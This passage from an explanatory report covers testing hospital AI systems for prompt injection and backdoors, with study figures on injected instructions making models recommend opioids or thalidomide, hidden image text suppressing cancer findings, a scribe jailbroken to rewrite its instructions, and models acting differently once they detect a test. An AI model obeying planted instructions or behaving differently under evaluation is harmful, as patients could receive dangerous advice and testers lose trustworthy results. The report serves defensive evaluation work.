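*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) lists attacks in which the trigger is sentence structure, writing style or the way a particular language model paraphrases text, none of which a word list would cover. The hospital also has to check for the right change in the output. If it checks only whether a summariser leaves out allergies, it could insert the correct trigger and still miss a backdoor that changes drug doses.

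A search that finds no trigger is weak evidence that the model has no backdoor. Suppose the hospital puts the chance of a backdoor at 1% before searching, and its search would find 30% of the backdoors it considers plausible. After finding nothing, it should lower its estimate only to about 0.7%. The 30% is a guess, because nobody knows what share of real triggers a list covers.

Another approach is to reword the input and see whether the answer changes, since rewording may remove the trigger. The researchers who compared malicious prompts with malicious fine-tuning used GPT-4o to reword their prompts, which lowered the attack success rate by an average of 43 percentage points for the fine-tuned GPT-4o and 17 points for Llama-3.3 70B. But when the malicious training included reworded prompts, rewording lowered the rate by only 10 points for GPT-4o and raised it by 1 point for Llama. If one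 model's paraphrasing style is the trigger, rewording with that model could activate the backdoor.

The same researchers found that training on more harmful examples tended to produce larger weights, but they point out that it's hard to tell whether a model's weights are unusually large without a clean version to compare. A hospital that buys a finished model usually won't have one. A hospital that trains the classifier itself can check the training notes for unusual strings that nearly always occur with the same outcome. That check wouldn't find a backdoor already in the model it started from, so the hospital also needs to know where that model came from.

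## How far synthetic attacks stand in for real ones

Most of the attacks described so far were synthetic, meaning that the people running the test made and inserted them. A hospital wants to know what would happen if an outsider tried to mislead its system. A successful synthetic attack is good evidence that a particular kind of text can mislead a system. It's much weaker evidence of how often real attackers would succeed, because they may write different text, have trouble getting it to the model, or face a newer model than the one tested.

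### Why testers use synthetic attacks

In the allergy test, the tester knows each patient's allergy, which notes contain a trigger and where the trigger is. After a real attack, a hospital would have to work this out from records that the attacker may have altered. It would also know only about the attacks that someone noticed, which are probably the clumsier ones.

Synthetic attacks also allow controls. In the simulated patient chats run by Lee, Jun and colleagues, some injections were meant to make the model recommend an opioid for a cough, a headache or dental pain. The unsafe recommendation persisted to the last turn in 18 of 36 chats. However, the model also repeated mildly inappropriate recommendations in 10 of the 36 opioid chats without an injection. Someone investigating a real attack would have only the attacked chats and might blame the attacker for all 18.

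A tester can repeat a synthetic attack after a software update, or on another hospital's system, without putting patients at risk. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) used images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers and added instructions, some of them hidden in the images, that told models to report nothing wrong. GPT-4o missed the cancer in 22% of its answers without the instructions and 89% with them. On a real ward, those mistakes could have delayed treatment.

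### Clues that the insertion leaves behind

Inserted text can differ from the rest of a note in ways that have nothing to do with the attack. A full name, for example, stands out among the underscores in a MIMIC note. A script might always put the trigger in the same place or leave an extra space after it. A polished sentence may look odd among a doctor's abbreviations. Text from a real attacker might have none of these features.

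Such clues are a serious problem when someone uses the notes to train or test a detector, a program that flags notes containing an attack. The detector could score almost perfectly by looking for the extra space. It would then have learned to recognise the tester's insertion method, and would miss a letter in which the attacker had typed the text. Clues can also affect a summariser, which might ignore a sentence that looks out of place or give it more weight than usual.

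To check for clues, the tester can train a simple classifier to tell triggered notes from sham notes. Its input should be only surface features, such as note length, spacing, and the number of capital letters, underscores and punctuation marks. The words are left out because the two inserted sentences are supposed to differ in meaning. The tester trains the classifier on half the patients and tests it on the other half, keeping both versions of a patient's note in the same half.

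With 200 patients, the test half contains 100 triggered notes and 100 sham notes, so guessing would get about 50% right. A score of 52% is no evidence of a giveaway, but 80% means that the triggered notes have some surface feature that the sham notes lack. The tester can then see which features the classifier relied on, correct the script or rewrite the sentences, and repeat the check.

This comparison can't reveal a clue that both versions share, such as an extra space that the script adds to every insertion. A second classifier should therefore compare sham notes with clean ones. It shouldn't use note length, since the sham note is always one sentence longer. Even if both classifiers do no better than guessing, a language model may still detect clues that they miss.

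Expert review is a different check. Lee, Jang and Choi had two physicians rate 100 MPIB passages for clinical plausibility, and the average rating was 4.19 out of 5. Lee, Jang and Choi point out that these ratings don't show how many passages contain clues. A physician could find a passage believable without noticing that every poisoned document has the same layout.

The detector needs testing on types of trigger and sources of notes that were absent from its training data. MPIB's standard split doesn't provide such a test, because every type of attack appears in both the training and test items. In this invented example, a tester trains a detector on MIMIC notes with two types of trigger, then tests it on other combinations of trigger type and note source.

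| Test notes | Triggered notes flagged | Sham notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Same trigger types, MIMIC | 97% | 2% |
| New trigger types, MIMIC | 58% | 2% |
| Same trigger types, another source | 95% | 31% |
| New trigger types, another source | 66% | 33% |

The detector misses many triggers of a new type, which shows that it had partly learned the wording of the old ones. It also flags about a third of the harmless notes from another source, possibly because it had learned to flag passages without underscores and that source doesn't use them. A tester who published only the top row would make the detector look far better to a hospital than it is.

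### Getting the text to the model

Most synthetic tests start with the trigger already in the model's input, but a real attacker has to get it there. How hard that is depends on the channel, the route the text takes to the model.

The 94.4% success rate from the simulated chats by Lee, Jun and colleagues covers only the 108 dialogues with an injection, not the 108 controls. Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI chatbot vulnerability produces unsafe medical recommendations, Korean research team finds* (2026) reported that more than 94 percent of tested interactions led to unsafe responses, but across all 216 dialogues the unsafe share at the main decision point was 49%. The 108 injected dialogues also cover only 12 clinical situations, because the researchers ran each situation three times on each of three models.

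In these dialogues, a script changed the patient's third message before it reached the model. In a smaller experiment with more advanced models, the researchers simulated malicious code in the patient's browser that added hidden instructions to the first message. They suggest that a compromised browser extension or plug-in could do this in practice.

Code that can rewrite what a patient sends can often also rewrite the reply on the screen, in which case the attacker doesn't need to manipulate the model. One advantage of manipulating the model is that the patient can ask follow-up questions and get answers that fit the bad advice.

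The channel also makes the attack more likely to succeed. The instructions arrived as part of the patient's own message, and a model is supposed to do what its user asks, so even a model that perfectly separated its user's requests from the contents of documents could have followed them. It should still have refused to recommend thalidomide in pregnancy, whoever was asking, so the study is good evidence of weak medical safeguards. But the 94.4% figure can't be used to predict how a model would respond to an instruction in a referral letter.

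Clusmann and colleagues describe a route more like that letter. Hospitals often receive scans from outside radiologists, on a disc or through a server, and someone could alter the images before they arrive. The researchers gave the altered images directly to the models, so they didn't test whether such images would get through.

With a retrieval system, the poisoned document also has to be among the few the system picks for a question. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) criticises earlier tests because they show what happens after retrieval but not whether ordinary questions would retrieve the poisoned document. MPIB has this limit by design, because it measures harm only once the system has retrieved that document.

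Lee, Jang and Choi did test retrieval on a small scale. For each question, they pooled one poisoned document, one good document and eight others, and tried three standard search methods. The poisoned document consistently ranked in the top three. But a random ranking would put it there 30% of the time, and the document had been written to fit the question. In a hospital library, it might compete with hundreds of documents on the same subject.

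### From a planted letter to a harmful decision

An invented example shows how much these steps matter. An attacker plants a false letter in a hospital's records. When a clinician asks a relevant question, the retrieval system has a 20% chance of reading the letter. If it does, the answer has a 60% chance of being harmful, and the clinician has a 30% chance of acting on a harmful answer.

0.20 × 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.036, or 3.6%

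Out of 1,000 such letters, the system would read 200 and give 120 harmful answers, and clinicians would act on 36 of those answers. A standard trigger test measures only how often a letter the system reads leads to a harmful answer, which is 60% here. The share of letters the system reads and the share of harmful answers clinicians act on are often guesses, and they can change the result far more.

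| | Low guess | Example | High guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system reads the letter | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| The answer is harmful, if the system reads it | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| The clinician acts on the harmful answer | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Overall | 0.25% | 3.6% | 21% |

The harm rate varies by only 10 percentage points in either direction, yet the highest overall figure is 84 times the lowest. Running more triggers would slightly reduce the uncertainty in the middle row but not in the others.

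A summariser that condenses every incoming letter always reads the planted one, so with the other figures unchanged, the overall chance is 18%. A model with a lower harm rate could therefore be more dangerous if the hospital uses it in a system that reads everything.

Each percentage must also describe the cases that got past the previous step. Suppose clinicians act on 30% of all the system's answers but on only 5% of the dangerous ones, because they recognise most of those. The correct figure for the last step is then 5%, and the overall chance falls to 0.6%. Using a percentage for all cases can also make the estimate too low, if the documents the system retrieves most easily are the most misleading.

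A hospital can measure the missing steps without harming anyone. For the first step, it can add a harmless document containing a distinctive phrase to a copy of its library, run past questions from clinicians, and count how often the system retrieves that document. The document should resemble something an outsider could plausibly submit. For the last step, the hospital can have clinicians work through simulated cases that include some harmful answers, then explain the exercise to them afterwards.

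The 3.6% covers one letter and one question. Staff may ask many questions over the years, and they copy text from old notes into new ones, so the risk could build up. A clinician who notices the false statement may remove it, however.

*Red-Teaming the Feedback Loop* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, simulates this kind of build-up in primary care with 1,000 synthetic patients. A single 10% disturbance led to a total error of 0.39, compared with 0.31 from accidental drift alone. A 1% disturbance, repeated over 100 cycles in which the system's output fed back into its input, led to an error of 2.94.

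The comparison is somewhat unfair, because 100 disturbances of 1% add up to ten times as much as one of 10%. The result also depends on how the simulation passes errors from one step to the next. Still, most trigger tests run each note once and discard the output, so they couldn't detect this kind of build-up. A tester could look for it by adding a triggered summary to the patient's record and having the system summarise the record again.

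### When the test triggers are too weak or too crude

A fixed set of triggers can understate what a persistent attacker would achieve, because the attacker can keep trying after a failure.

The opposite mistake is to test only with crude triggers and give the system credit for blocking them. Suppose a hospital's system has a filter in front of the model. The filter blocks 90 of 100 crude triggers, and the model follows 8 of the other 10. The filter blocks only 10 of 100 subtler triggers, and the model follows 27 of the other 90. The crude triggers look stronger in a test of the model alone, where they succeed 80% of the time and the subtler ones 30%. Against the whole system, the crude triggers succeed 8% of the time and the subtler ones 27%.

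A hospital that tried only the crude triggers would think its system was much safer than it is. A tester who had only the model, without the filter, might drop the subtler triggers as too weak. It's therefore best to test the whole system with both kinds of trigger and record whether the filter or the model stopped each one.

Planted statements are the clearest case of subtler text because they contain no command for a filter to detect. A filter would have to detect that the cold-milk advice is wrong in order to block it.

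Subtler text can be less effective. When Clusmann and colleagues made the text in their images too faint for people to notice easily, the share of cancers missed fell from 69% to 14% for Claude 3 Opus and from 58% to 33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The faint text was probably harder for those models to read too. It worked about as well as clearly visible text on GPT-4o and Reka Core, so a tester can't assume that hiding text will strengthen or weaken an attack.

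### Results that go out of date

Most published success rates come from models that developers have since replaced. Clusmann and colleagues tested models from 2024, and the main experiment by Lee, Jun and colleagues used three small models whose training data ended in 2023 or 2024. These rates aren't reliable estimates for the systems hospitals can buy now.

Newer models aren't automatically safer, though. In October 2025, Lee, Jun and colleagues used their browser attack to try to make three of the most advanced models at the time recommend thalidomide to a pregnant patient with nausea. The attack worked in all five runs on GPT-5, all five on Gemini 2.5 Pro and four of five on Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Without the injection, none of the models recommended the drug.

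Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model, refused to recommend thalidomide in all three runs in the main experiment. But the browser attack had been refined, so the difference doesn't show that the newer Claude model was more vulnerable. There were also very few runs, all about the same patient. Even five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate as low as 57%.

A small check by Lee, Jang and Choi suggests that progress in resisting injections may depend on where the injection is. In July 2026 they ran GPT-5.5 on MPIB's test items. On the 64 items with an injection in a retrieved document, none of its answers reached grade 3, the threshold for clinical harm, compared with 24 of the answers from Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model. When the injection was in the user's question, GPT-5.5's harm rate was 63%, only slightly below the 66% for Qwen-2.5-72B, another 2024 model.

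The zero isn't quite as good as it looks, because the judge classified 52 of GPT-5.5's 64 answers about documents as refusals, and a system that refuses so often may be of little use to a clinician. The judge also gave 26 of the 64 a grade of 2, for moderate errors that could mislead, so at least 14 answers were both refusals and potentially misleading. Lee, Jang and Choi describe this as a limited check and don't use it to rank models.

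A company can also change a product without changing the underlying model, for example by adding a filter. Microsoft (2026) noted in its description of attempts to manipulate AI assistants that several previously reported behaviours no longer occurred. A published rate should therefore include the test date and the exact version of the whole system.

Developers often include injection results in a model's system card, the document describing its tests and limits. These results can be more recent than any in a medical journal. Before relying on them, a hospital should check whether the tests used clinical text and what counted as a successful attack. A model that resists instructions planted on a shopping website might still follow one in a discharge letter, and a test that only measures whether the model disobeys the user wouldn't show whether it accepts a false diagnosis.

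The best protection against outdated results is to keep the notes, triggers and scoring rules and rerun the test whenever the system changes. If the attack's success rate drops, the tester should also try new wordings, because the developer may have trained the model on the old ones.

### Notes that look like a test

A model may behave differently if it detects that it's being tested. The underscores or impossible dates in a MIMIC note can reveal the test, and the model may even have memorised MIMIC notes during training. A request to spot false information can also reveal the test if a real clinician would ask for a summary instead.

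It's unclear how much this affects tests with clinical notes. A model that suspected a test might be more careful than usual, which would make the system look safer than it is. It might also decide that nobody will use the answer and follow an instruction it would otherwise question.

A tester can look for the effect by running the same triggers in two sets of notes, one with the underscores and one with invented names and dates in their place. The sham notes also need both versions, since filling the gaps could change the outputs for other reasons. If the net effect clearly differs between the two sets, the result for the more realistic notes is the better guide. Running the notes through the hospital's actual software with its usual instructions also helps, because a bare question put directly to the model looks much more like an experiment.

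Neither step can rule the problem out, because a model might recognise a test from a clue the tester hasn't noticed, just as a detector might.

### Documented attacks

As of October 2026, there appears to be no public report of anyone planting text in a patient's record to mislead an AI system. The October 2026 review by Goh and colleagues still describes instructions in imported notes as a possibility, and cites researchers' demonstrations in its discussion of injections. An attack may have gone unreported or been covered by a less prominent source.

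Several reports about medical AI products sound like accounts of real attacks but aren't. *The Silent Global Breach* (2026), by the security company HiddenLayer, describes a weakness in a widely used AI scribe, a tool that writes notes from a doctor's conversation with a patient. One of the company's researchers had seen their own doctor using it. Within two hours, the team had found a way to combine hidden injected instructions with a flaw in the service that produced the tool's PDF files. Despite its title, the report describes a discovery by researchers rather than an attack. It suggests that a certified product can have such a weakness without its users knowing.

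Another security company, Mindgard, tested Heidi, a scribe that about 1,250 doctors and other front-line staff use in New Zealand's emergency departments. According to the Otago Daily Times' *AI scribe concerns highlighted after 'jailbreak' exercise*, Mindgard got Heidi to rewrite its own standing instructions, after which it gave diagnoses and advice on making bombs. Heidi's head of security replied that a user would have to do this deliberately in their own session, and that no patient data was exposed. That reply is reasonable, but Mindgard typed its prompts directly into the tool, so the exercise doesn't show whether text from a patient or a referral letter could have the same effect.

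Some published attacks are imaginary. Karolinska Institutet (2026) describes a scenario in which people book many normal-looking appointments and recite scripted symptoms. A scribe writes these symptoms into the records, and developers later train other systems on those records. The institute calls this "hypothetical threat modelling, not a documented incident".

Lists of AI incidents don't always separate simulated attacks from real ones. Every patient in the study by Lee, Jun and colleagues was simulated, but the OECD's incident monitor has an entry for it, titled *Medical AI Chatbots Vulnerable to Prompt Injection Attacks, Risking Harmful Advice* (2026), and the AI Incident Database includes a Korea JoongAng Daily article about it. Anyone who counts entries to estimate how common attacks are should first read what each one describes.

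Real incidents involving hospitals and AI can also be privacy problems in which nobody planted any text. *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data to unapproved AI* (Diaz, 2026) reports that an employee put patients' data into a tool the hospital hadn't approved.

Outside patient records, people have tried to manipulate AI systems with planted text. Over 60 days, Microsoft examined AI-related links in emails and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies, some of them in health. The companies had hidden instructions behind buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking a button sent the user's AI assistant a prompt to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft counted attempts but gives no success rate. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time.

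All 31 were real businesses rather than hackers or scammers, and ready-made tools had made the technique easy. This suggests that a hospital's first attacker may be someone with a product to sell. The test in which injections made a model recommend nifedipine is closer to these cases than the allergy test. A hospital could reasonably add a trigger that promotes a particular drug, device or clinic, especially because a clinician might see nothing wrong with the resulting advice.

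Google has tried to find out how much real attackers use injected instructions, starting with the public web because it's easy to observe. According to SecurityWeek, its researchers searched archived web pages for known patterns, then used a model and human reviewers to remove false alarms. The researchers found pranks, attempts to keep AI systems away, tricks to improve search rankings, helpful guidance and some malicious text.

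The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Without the number of pages, it's hard to tell whether that increase is large. Neither Google nor Forcepoint, a security company that did its own search, found sophisticated coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint found the same templates on several sites, which it took as a sign of organised tools. A search for known patterns will mostly find crude text, so subtler attacks could be more common than these results suggest.

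Hospital records are private, so nobody can search them in the same way. A planted statement would also look like an ordinary mistake in a note, and a clinician who noticed it would probably just correct it. The lack of documented cases is therefore only weak evidence that there have been none.

A hospital could search its records for sentences addressed to software and for hidden text in imported documents, which would probably find some of the cruder injected instructions. To find planted statements, someone would have to check suspicious claims against lab results or prescriptions, or ask the clinic that supposedly made them. When staff correct a serious error in a note, it would help if they also recorded where the false text came from, because several errors from one outside source would be worth investigating.
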